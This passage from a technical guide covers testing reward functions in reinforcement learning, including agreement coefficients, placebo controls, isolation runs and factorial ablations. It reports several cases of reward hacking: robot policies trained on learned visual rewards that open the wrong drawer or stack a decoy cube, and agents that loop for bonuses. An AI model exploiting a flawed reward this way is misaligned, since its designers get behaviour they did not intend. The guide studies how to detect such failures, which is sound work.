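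The last two checks concern how a team designs and reports its reward. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their reward by trial and error, which can fit the reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Only one of the ten papers fully stated the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending an episode. Without all four, nobody else can calculate the returns in the table above.

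### Putting a number on the agreement

Knox and colleagues' ordering check finds faults one pair at a time but does not measure how good a reward is overall. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a measure for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person compares pairs of rollouts, and the tester checks whether the returns put each pair in the same order. Let P be the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ pairs that tie only in the person's judgment. The coefficient is

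$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If the reward ranks eight of ten pairs as the person does, reverses one, and scores equally one that the person ranked, the coefficient is 7/√90, or about 0.74.

The items in a pair can also be mixtures of outcomes, so the coefficient can help detect a reward that makes risky policies score too high. In the paper's driving example, success returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so it ranks above the parked car under this reward. If a person would rather leave the car parked but agrees with the rest of the order, there is one disagreement in six pairs, and the coefficient is 0.67. With only the three pure outcomes, it would be 1.

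Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged when all the rollouts have the same distribution of starting states and run forever. If the rollouts stop partway, the potential left over at the end can differ between them and change their ranking.

EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares two reward functions. It removes the effect of potential-based shaping from both, then measures how closely their values correlate. A distance of 0 means they are equivalent. As Muslimani and colleagues point out, this requires a ground-truth reward to compare against, which most teams do not have. EPIC suits a team that already trusts one reward and wants to replace it with one that is faster to compute or easier to learn from.

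Some evidence suggests that the coefficient helps people design rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight weights in Lunar Lander to match an expert's preferences. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, the expert's choice for each pair, and the returns under their current weights. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained policies on each person's final reward. On average, the policies touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts for people who saw the coefficient and 20% for the others. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. People who saw the coefficient adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others, so it did not save much labor.

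A good score covers only the rollouts that somebody compared, which may be too few to make the score reliable. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested how well the coefficient predicted which rewards would train preferred drivers in a racing game, using up to 400 recorded preferences. The coefficient was reliable only once the set reached a certain size. The project's design runs had collected 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, so the paper concludes that the coefficient was unlikely to have helped much.

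More comparisons do not help if they leave out the behavior that matters. For the vehicle with two bonuses, a set with only finishes and stalls would give a perfect coefficient of 1 because it contains no loops. The average can also hide a tempting failure that is in the set. A reward that orders 95 pairs correctly but gets all five pairs with a tempting failure wrong still scores 0.90.

### The wrong drawer

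Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, showed that an average can hide serious failures. They trained robot policies on learned visual rewards, which are models that score a robot's performance from an instruction and camera frames. In their main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the drawer above it already partly open. They counted a *wrong-object failure* when the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. These labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models never received.

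The main reward was Robometer, a model that estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded. As a control, Luo and colleagues trained the same starting policy with the same algorithm and budget, but rewarded it for how far the middle drawer had actually opened. They also tried a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and Robometer's own published recipe, which combines a penalty for each step with predicted progress. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and 14.1% were wrong-object failures.

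| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Actual drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 3 | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A team that watched only the success rate would have seen an improvement in every row. The last row shows the results of a fix. After each attempt, the researchers moved every object the instruction did not name back to its starting position in the simulator, re-rendered the frames and scored those instead. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward. When they re-rendered the frames without moving anything back, wrong-object failures rose as before.

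The effect also appeared on a real robot arm when Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical copy of the cabinet, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the actual opening, a difference of 14.2 points between the two rewards (95% interval about 4 to 25). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the actual opening. Policies trained on the re-rendered reward made wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

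Robometer had passed the usual accuracy test. That test measures the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. Between successes and wrong-object failures alone, it was only 0.539. Of the 424 failures, 352 were of other kinds, mostly attempts that made little progress, and Robometer separated those from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

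$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

The easy failures outnumbered the wrong-object failures by almost five to one, so they largely determined the average. Luo and colleagues also rescored attempts after changing the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle drawer. Its score depended on whether the robot opened any drawer, and hardly at all on which one the instruction named.

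### Predicting which failures will grow

Robometer did not rank wrong-object failures above successes on this policy's attempts. They averaged 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes. Training made them more common anyway, and the reason lies in the mathematics of training with a KL penalty. If β is the penalty's coefficient, the best policy changes the frequency of each rollout according to

$$\text{new frequency} \propto \text{old frequency} \times e^{\,\text{reward}/\beta}$$

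Suppose β is 0.5 and every rollout of a given kind has the same reward.

| Outcome | Old share | Reward | Old share × exp(reward/0.5) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.80 | 0.991 | 37.6% |
| Wrong object | 15% | 0.75 | 0.672 | 25.5% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.20 | 0.970 | 36.8% |

The reward ranks the outcomes correctly, and success nearly doubles. But wrong-object failures also rise from 15% to 25.5%, because both outcomes gain probability that the low-scoring failures lose. With β at 0.1, which allows the policy to move further, success reaches about 68% and wrong-object failures about 31%.

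When training is gentle (β is large), an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all the rollouts it competes with. In the example, that average is 0.40 and the wrong-object reward is 0.75, so wrong-object failures become more common. Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter most. In training from a second starting policy on a different drawer layout, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest across all training stages were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also used GRPO to train on Robometer in a smaller experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

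To check a candidate reward against the rule for gentle training, the team runs the starting policy, labels each rollout by outcome, scores the rollouts with that reward, and compares the average score for each tempting failure with the average for its competitors.

### Which outcomes compete

Two outcomes *compete* if the policy can produce one in place of the other. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other outcome, so Luo and colleagues compared its score with the average of all attempts. Their second task needed a different comparison. The robot had to stack a bright red target cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or nearly the same red. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the cubes, the policy usually reached for the same place and stacked the other cube. Stacking the decoy therefore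 competed with stacking the target.

With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave a higher score to the cube taken from the lower position, whether it was the target or the decoy, so the check predicted trouble only when the decoy was there. When training also included the blue decoy, Robometer's scores depended more on which cube the robot stacked. The policy made one choice of position for both decoys, so the combined scores favored the target. The table shows all nine predictions.

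| Task and setup | Reward | Average score, wrong object | Average score, competitors | Wrong-object failures predicted to grow? | Rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | yes* | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | yes* | 17% → 20% |
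| Drawer | Re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | no | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in lower position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in upper position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, both decoys in lower position | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in lower position | Re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | no | 20% → 0% |

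Luo and colleagues made the two starred predictions after training and the other seven before it. All nine held when the true outcome was compared with that of control runs. The small rise with the re-rendered drawer reward matched the rise in its control. This is a good record, but it comes from one team and two tasks, and several of the studies share a starting policy.

Testers also have to judge which outcomes compete with each other. With the near-red decoy in the upper position, training eliminated wrong-object stacks, even though they averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. Comparing only those two averages would have led a tester to predict that the failure would become more common. One way to find out which outcomes compete is to swap the objects and watch what the policy does, as Luo and colleagues did.

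The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For Robometer on the first drawer policy, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures across eight runs, and the researchers measured 10.2. For a reward based on a separate success classifier, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, and they measured 16. The rule can only reweight behavior that the starting policy already shows, so it cannot predict a failure that first appears during training.

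The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in these studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. If there is no simulator to supply the labels, a person can watch the videos of that one batch and label them by hand.

### Applying the check to a sum of terms

Luo and colleagues tested learned rewards, mostly one at a time. The closest they came to a composite reward was Robometer's recipe and a control that multiplied Robometer's score by that of the success classifier. Applying their check to a weighted sum of hand-written terms is therefore an extension that their experiments do not test. The arithmetic carries over, though, because average returns add up term by term:

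$$\text{margin} = \sum_i w_i \left( \bar r_i^{\,\text{failure}} - \bar r_i^{\,\text{competitors}} \right)$$

Here each $\bar r_i$ is term $i$'s average total per rollout, first for the tempting failure and then for its competitors. Each part of the sum is one term's contribution to the margin. A positive margin means gentle training should make the failure more common.

For the vehicle with two bonuses, if finishing is the only alternative to looping, the margin is the total reward for looping minus the total reward for finishing. This is −4 with one bonus and 2 with both.

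Now suppose that looping can also replace stalling, and that the starting policy finishes in 20% of rollouts, loops in 10% and stalls in 70%, with no reward for stalling. The task reward then contributes −2 and each bonus contributes 5.4, so the margin is 3.4 with just one bonus. Finishing is still the best policy, but a training run with one bonus could show more loops for a while early in training, because most of the alternatives to looping are stalls.

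This breakdown works only when the reward is a weighted sum. If one term multiplies or switches off another, the team has to score each rollout with the complete formula. This can also catch a bad fix, such as a simpler one that Luo and colleagues tried for the drawer task. Their rule gave Robometer's score as the reward only if no object left out of the instruction had moved more than 1 mm. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer further than that. Training on the new rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Scoring the 88 recorded successes with this rule would have shown the problem in advance.

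## Training with one term at a time

Scoring recordings shows how a reward ranks behavior already collected, but the team has to train an agent to find out what a learning algorithm will do with that reward. Isolation runs do this one term at a time and come in two forms.

A *term-only run* uses the term as the entire reward. It shows what behavior the term produces when no other term counteracts it, and whether the learner can respond to it at all. A *task-plus-term run* adds the term to the task reward. Comparing it with a run on the task reward alone shows whether the term makes the policy better at the task.

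For some terms, only one of these tests makes sense. For example, a correct potential-based shaping term gives every policy the same total from a given starting state, so the team learns nothing from a term-only run.

### A term can fail alone and still be needed

Suppose a robot earns a point for each unit of speed, loses a point for each unit of energy, and can do one of three things.

| Behavior | Speed | Energy cost | Reward: speed alone | Reward: energy penalty alone | Reward: sum |
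|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrashing | 5 | 6 | 5 | −6 | −1 |
| Walking | 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

An agent rewarded only for speed learns to thrash, and one trained only on the energy penalty learns to stand still, but one trained on the sum of the two learns to walk. A team that rejected any term that didn't produce walking by itself would reject both, even though they work together. The opposite happened with the vehicle, whose two bonuses each passed when tested alone but failed together.

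A run with only one term should therefore be judged instead by whether the policy did what that term rewards. With only an energy penalty, the robot should stand still. If it thrashes, the penalty probably has the wrong sign. If it stands still with only the speed term, the learner probably got too little signal to start moving.

Neither term-only run produces walking, so recordings from the two runs would not include the behavior that maximizes the summed reward. The recordings would not help with choosing the weights either, because that requires figures for walking. If the energy penalty has weight w, walking scores 4 − 2w, thrashing scores 5 − 6w and standing still scores 0, so walking scores highest for any w between 0.25 and 2.

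A run with the task reward plus one other term can also mislead if the team measures the wrong thing. If speed is the task reward, adding the energy penalty appears to do harm, because speed falls from 5 to 4. But distance per unit of energy improves from 0.83 to 2.

### Setting up the runs

An isolation run is only useful as a comparison, so only the reward can change. The starting policy, training data or environments, optimizer settings, and budget of rollouts and updates all have to stay the same. The budget is easy to get wrong because some training signals add extra updates.

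Each version also needs several random seeds. The seed determines the random choices made during training, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different results. Using the same seeds for every version lets the team compare versions using pairs of runs that share a seed.

The team should judge the result by a task measure outside the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners who had recently designed a reward. To judge their rewards, 18 had watched the trained agent, 15 had plotted some performance metric, and two had scored example rollouts. Six had plotted the return under the reward they were changing, which can rise just because the new reward gives more for the same behavior.

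Writing down a prediction before the run makes it harder to explain away a surprise. For the energy penalty, the prediction might be that the robot will stop moving within 200 updates. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a preprint on training language-model agents, Wang (2026) put a cryptographic digest of each prediction in a public file before the run finished, so outsiders could check whether the prediction had later been changed. Publishing the digest before the run starts is stricter, because people can see partial results while a run is in progress.

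The last item is a *stopping rule*. Suppose a policy's success rate stays at 50% throughout training, and the team tests it 30 times on 32 attempts each. Each test has a standard error of about 9 points, and the highest of the 30 scores will average about 68%. A team that stops at the highest-scoring checkpoint would report a false improvement of 18 points. Fixing the number of updates in advance and running a larger test at the end avoids this error. One of Wang's baselines averaged 32.8% over its last six small tests and scored 45.0% on a final test of 140 games.

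### Placebo controls

Adding a term to the task reward can change the size of the updates, how much the policy explores, the prompt, or the amount of computation. If the run with the added term beats the run on the task reward alone, any of these changes might have produced the improvement, rather than something the term taught the policy.

A *placebo term* keeps as many of these side effects as possible but removes the real term's content. A team can make one by computing the real term and shuffling its values among rollouts, which preserves their average and spread but breaks their connection to what the policy did. The team then trains separately with the task reward alone, with the real term added, and with the placebo added. The difference between the placebo and task-reward-only results is the effect of adding a term regardless of its content, and the difference between the real-term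 and placebo results is the effect of the content.

In a small example, *TR-ICRL* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B messages about whether its earlier answers were right, without training the model. Accuracy was higher with real messages than with spurious ones, and higher with spurious ones than with the plain baseline. The paper suggests that on hard questions, where the model keeps failing, a message that it is wrong makes it reconsider even if the message carries no information. Comparing real messages only with the baseline would have credited that effect to their content.

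### Random rewards that raised math scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports the best-known placebo result for language models. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for math, with five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Change on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | +29.1 |
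| Majority vote | The model's most common answer in 64 tries before training | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that had won such a vote | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

On this model and benchmark, a new reward that raised the score by 20 points would have done slightly worse than flipping a coin.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight general-purpose models and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under every reward except the random one. The two OLMo2 models improved much only when rewarded for correct answers, and the Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the spurious rewards. The researchers also tested two published methods, training on majority votes and training on a single labeled example. Both helped Qwen models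 but rarely helped the others.

The effect of each reward also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate all the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a behavior the model already showed. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (One table in the paper gives 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the score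 by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Without any training, making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

One follow-up resembles the speed and energy example. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers but was right more often when it didn't. Rewarding format alone made the model worse, but when the researchers rewarded format only in answers without Python, the model improved by 8.9 points. A team that had tested the format term alone on this model would have rejected the term.

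### Why a coin flip can change a model at all

Random rewards should cancel out, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so even a good answer has an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues argue that the bias comes from *clipping*, which stops a GRPO update from moving a token's probability too far from its old value (a token is a word or part of one).

A common clipping setting is 20% in each direction. For a token with probability 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an increase. It does stop further decreases once the probability falls below 0.72. A token with probability 0.1 has limits of 0.12 and 0.08, and both can apply. Over many coin flips, this favors whatever the model was already likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes Python. Without clipping, the gain no longer appeared reliably in 650 steps of training,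 and some runs improved while others got worse, depending on the seed.

One objection to this account is that the model saw the test questions in its original training data, a problem called contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) makes this case, and Gupta and Joshi (2026) summarize its main evidence in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the network's internal workings and argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. Its tests counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. That rule by itself cannot distinguish a memorized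 answer from one the model had learned to work out.

Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, partly disagree with both explanations. They found that clipping under spurious rewards makes the model more confident, but that greater confidence alone does not improve its answers. They also argue that spurious rewards can help without contamination. Gupta and Joshi report that Chen and colleagues saw gains on models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the clipping bias is too small to carry a useful signal.

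A simpler objection concerns the starting score. In a critique of several reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu say that results offered as evidence of better reasoning should at least beat what better prompting alone achieves. This matters here because the Python sentence accounts for 15 points without any training.

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. A team testing a reward does not need to settle it, since a gain on Qwen2.5-Math is weak evidence that the reward's content helped under any of these explanations. Shao and colleagues accept this in the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, where they write that large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The conference version recommends spurious rewards as a routine control. Gupta and Joshi recommend random-reward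 and format-reward baselines, more than one model family, and test questions written after the model's training data ends.

These placebos replaced the whole reward, so they show how training on any reward can change a model, but they do not isolate the effect of adding one signal to a reward that already works.

### Random text as a training target

Wang's study comes closer, although the signal was not a reward term. Wang used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game, with a reward for success. The model also had to predict what it would see after each action. An extra update then trained it to reproduce the correct prediction word by word. This is called an *auxiliary loss*, a second training objective that changes the network without passing through the reward. (Wang also tested the predictions as a reward term, which ended in collapse for reasons to do with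 normalization.)

Such a loss is meant to help a model act better by teaching it to predict its surroundings. To test this, Wang kept the extra update but replaced the correct predictions with text that could not help. One placebo used real predictions from the wrong situations, another used random strings in the prediction format, and a third used random words without the format. As a control, Wang used no target text and ran a second training pass over the same data, to check whether extra computation alone would help. The table shows the success rate of each finished policy over 140 games.

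| Extra training | Seed 0 | Seed 42 | Seed 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Second pass, no target text | 48.6% | – | – |
| Correct predictions | 68.6% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| Shuffled predictions | 81.4% | 67.9% | – |
| Random strings in the format | 87.1% | – | – |
| Random words, no format | 67.9% | – | – |

The third row is about 15 points above the first, but the content of the predictions did not produce this gain. The placebos averaged 78.8% at seed 0, compared with 68.6% for the correct predictions, and the one placebo tested at seed 42 also did better, by 10 points. Without the placebos, the gain would have seemed to come from learning to predict the world. Extra computation does not explain the gain either, since the second pass scored close to the baseline, and adding random noise to the updates gave no gain in a further control. Wang concludes that training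 on some text, whatever it says, acts as a regularizer, which steadies learning without teaching the task.

In Wang's rougher training-time tests, which cover three seeds for each of the two main placebos, the placebos averaged 66.2% and the correct predictions 60.9%. Variation between seeds could easily produce that gap, so it does not show that nonsense is better than correct predictions. The 15-point gain is also uncertain. Paired by seed, the improvements are 25.7, 17.2 and 3.5 points, and a standard 95% interval for their average runs from about −12 to 43.

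The result also varied with the model and task. On the larger Qwen3-8B, training on correct predictions ended at zero success in two of three seeds and reached 85.0% in the other. The single run with shuffled predictions reached 79.3%. The content of the predictions may therefore have made training more likely to fail at that size, though six runs across all the versions are too few to be sure. In WebShop, a simulated online store, correct predictions raised success by 3 points with one seed and lowered it by 14 with another, so there was no dependable gain to explain.

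### Rewards tuned to one learner

A reward that beats its placebo may still work only with the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 with a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The task measure is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

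They call a reward *overfit* when it does well in the settings used to tune it but loses to another reward across a wider range. If M(r, D) is the average task score of policies trained on reward r in settings D, then r₁ is overfit to the settings D₁ if there is some r₂ for which

$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \quad \text{and} \quad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D)$$

where D is the wider range. The settings include the learning algorithm, its parameters and the environment.

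Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. They ranked the rewards by task score, changed one setting, and ranked them again. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. A correlation of 0.07 means that the better of two rewards under one discount factor was also better under the other about 54% of the time.

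They then compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, with the highest between PPO and a related method, A2C. One reward led to 232,055 steps without hunger over training with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible 1,000,000. These were extreme results picked from many, so the researchers ran both again 30 times. The averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a large difference but much smaller than in the first runs.

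Some of the disagreement between rankings is probably noise. Each score is an average of only ten runs, and noisy scores would lower the correlation even if the true order never changed. Correlating two batches of runs with identical settings would show how much of the disagreement is noise, but the published correlations only compare different settings. Booth and colleagues repeated several of the comparisons with the largest differences 1,000 times with Q-learning and found the same pattern, so noise doesn't explain the largest differences.

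### What experts did with an hour

To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train the best agent they could. Most were PhD students, and all came from four American research universities. Each chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could watch the task measure separately from their own reward. They tried an average of 4.1 rewards each. Nearly all of them added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task measure alone.

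Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit it, meaning that another reward they had tried did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted one that scored 1,031. But it was easy to be counted as overfitting. The required gap of 20,000 is only 4 steps in each 200-step episode, and each rejected reward gave a participant another chance to show that gap on any of the three algorithms. The 68% therefore suggests that overfitting is common, but it is not a precise rate.

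Many of the rewards also had a fault that did not depend on the algorithm. Only 47% of the submitted rewards made the right policy optimal when food and water were in opposite corners, compared with 83% when they were in adjacent ones. Most participants had scored each state by how good it seemed, without adding up the reward the agent would collect over time. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being thirsty. The optimal policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. An isolation run in an easy layout could miss a fault like this.

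More recent work on language models also finds that the effect of a reward depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so many published results about rewards may not hold for other model families.

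The result of an isolation run therefore holds for the learner, settings and weight that the team tested. The team should record these with the result and repeat the run if the algorithm, discount factor or starting model changes. Booth and colleagues also suggest defining the reward twice, once as a statement of the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The team can then retune the training reward for a new learner without changing what counts as success.

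## Ablation designs that can detect interactions

Isolation runs show what a term does alone or alongside the task reward. To find out how terms affect each other, a team has to train on combinations of them. Many published ablations leave out the runs that would reveal an interaction.

### Measuring an interaction

The smallest design that measures an interaction has four conditions. Suppose a team is considering two terms, A and B. It trains with neither, with A, with B and with both, keeping the task reward and all other settings the same. If J is the average score of the trained policies on the task objective, the interaction is

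$$I = J(AB) - J(A) - J(B) + J(\text{neither})$$

If the success rates are 40% with neither term, 52% with A alone, 50% with B alone and 45% with both, then A adds 12 points by itself and B adds 10. Together they would reach 62% if their effects added up, but they reach only 45%, so the interaction is I = 45 − 52 − 50 + 40 = −17 points.

The interaction is also the amount by which one term changes the effect of the other. A adds 12 points by itself, but when B is already present, its effect is 12 − 17 = −5 points. Likewise, B's effect falls from +10 to −7 points when A is already present.

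As in isolation runs, J must measure task performance, not the training return. For the vehicle that finished with either bonus alone but looped with both, I is −10 on the task score.

Whether two terms interact, and how strongly, can depend on the scale. Suppose success is 50% with neither term, 90% with either one and 98.8% with both. The odds of success are then 1:1 with neither term, 9:1 with either one and 81:1 with both, so each term multiplies the odds by nine whether or not the other is there. In percentage points, I is about −31, which could be mistaken for serious interference but is negative only because success can't exceed 100%. When scores are close to 0% or 100%, it's worth checking whether an interaction also appears on the odds scale.

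### What adding or removing one term misses

Two common designs need fewer training runs. An add-one design compares the task reward alone with the task reward plus each term separately. A leave-one-out ablation compares the full reward with versions that each omit one term. In the example above, the add-one results suggest keeping both terms, since each raises success when added alone. The leave-one-out results suggest dropping one of them, since success rises from 45% to 50% without A and to 52% without B. Neither design includes all four conditions, so I can't be calculated from either.

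Three made-up pairs show how this goes wrong. The numbers are success rates in percent.

| Pair | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Effect of adding either | Effect of removing either | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | +20 | 0 | −20 |
| Harmful together | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | +20 | −20 |
| Useful only together | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | −20 | +20 |

With the redundant pair, leave-one-out shows an effect of zero for each term, because the remaining term provides the same benefit. A team that concludes neither term matters and deletes both loses 20 points. With the harmful pair, removing either term fixes the problem, so leave-one-out gives equal reason to blame A or B. A team that tested only removing A would probably blame A, although A is harmless without B.

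The pair that is useful only together has the opposite problem. Removing either term lowers the score by 20 points, so adding the two effects gives 40, but removing both terms also lowers the score by only 20.

The redundant and harmful pairs have the same interaction, I = −20, so an ablation report should give all four scores as well as I. Dropping one term from the redundant pair saves resources, while dropping one from the harmful pair is urgent.

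### How many seeds an interaction needs

An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it contains the noise of four averages instead of two. Suppose the success rate has a standard deviation of 8 points between seeds, and each condition has five seeds. The standard error of one average is 8/√5, or about 3.6 points. It is √2 × 3.6, or about 5.1 points, for a difference between two conditions, and √4 × 3.6, or about 7.2 points, for an interaction.

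In the worked example, the 95% interval for I runs from about −32 to −2. The team can be fairly sure that the terms interfere with each other, but it can't tell how badly. It also can't be sure that using both terms is worse than using B alone, because the difference is 5 points with a standard error of 5.1.

Reducing the standard error of I to 5.1 takes ten seeds per condition, or 40 runs, while a single difference reaches the same standard error with 10 runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction at the 5% significance level, the team needs about 20 seeds per condition, or 80 runs for one pair of terms. Testing each finished policy on more episodes doesn't replace these runs, because it only measures the same few policies more precisely, and the noise that matters here is the variation between policies.

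Testing many pairs also raises the chance of a false alarm. Five terms form ten pairs, and if no pair interacts, ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The team can name the pairs it suspects of interacting in advance, or treat a surprising interaction as tentative and repeat the four conditions for that pair with new seeds.

### Testing every combination, or half of them

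A *full factorial* design trains on every combination of terms. Five terms require 2⁵ = 32 conditions, or 160 runs with five seeds each. The table compares the designs for five optional terms, again with a standard deviation of 8 points. The task reward is always on.

| Design | Conditions | Runs | Standard error, one term's effect | Standard error, one interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one term | 6 | 30 | 5.1 | cannot estimate |
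| Leave one out | 6 | 30 | 5.1 | cannot estimate |
| None, each term, each pair | 16 | 80 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Half-fraction | 16 | 80 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| All combinations | 32 | 160 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The figures for testing all pairs come from comparing the relevant conditions directly. The factorial designs are more precise because every run helps estimate every effect. Half of the 160 runs include A and half don't, so the estimated effect of A is the difference between two averages of 80 runs each.

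A factorial design therefore needs fewer runs than it seems to. Running all 32 combinations with one seed each takes only two more runs than leave-one-out with five seeds. The standard errors are about 2.8 for a term and 5.7 for an interaction, both lower than in the smaller designs with five seeds. The drawback is that a strange result in one condition could be a real effect or a bad seed, and there is no second run to check it against.

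The *half-fraction* keeps 16 of the 32 combinations. One way to choose them is to keep those with an odd number of terms: the five single terms, the ten sets of three, and the full set. Each term is then on in eight combinations, and both terms in any pair are on in four.

The half-fraction makes some effects impossible to tell apart. If each term is labeled +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, the five labels multiply to +1 in every one of the 16 combinations, so the product of the labels for A and B always equals the product for C, D and E. The estimated interaction of A and B therefore also includes any three-way interaction of C, D and E, and running more seeds won't separate them. Similarly, each estimated single-term effect includes any four-way interaction of the other terms. Using the half-fraction means assuming that these higher interactions are small enough to ignore.

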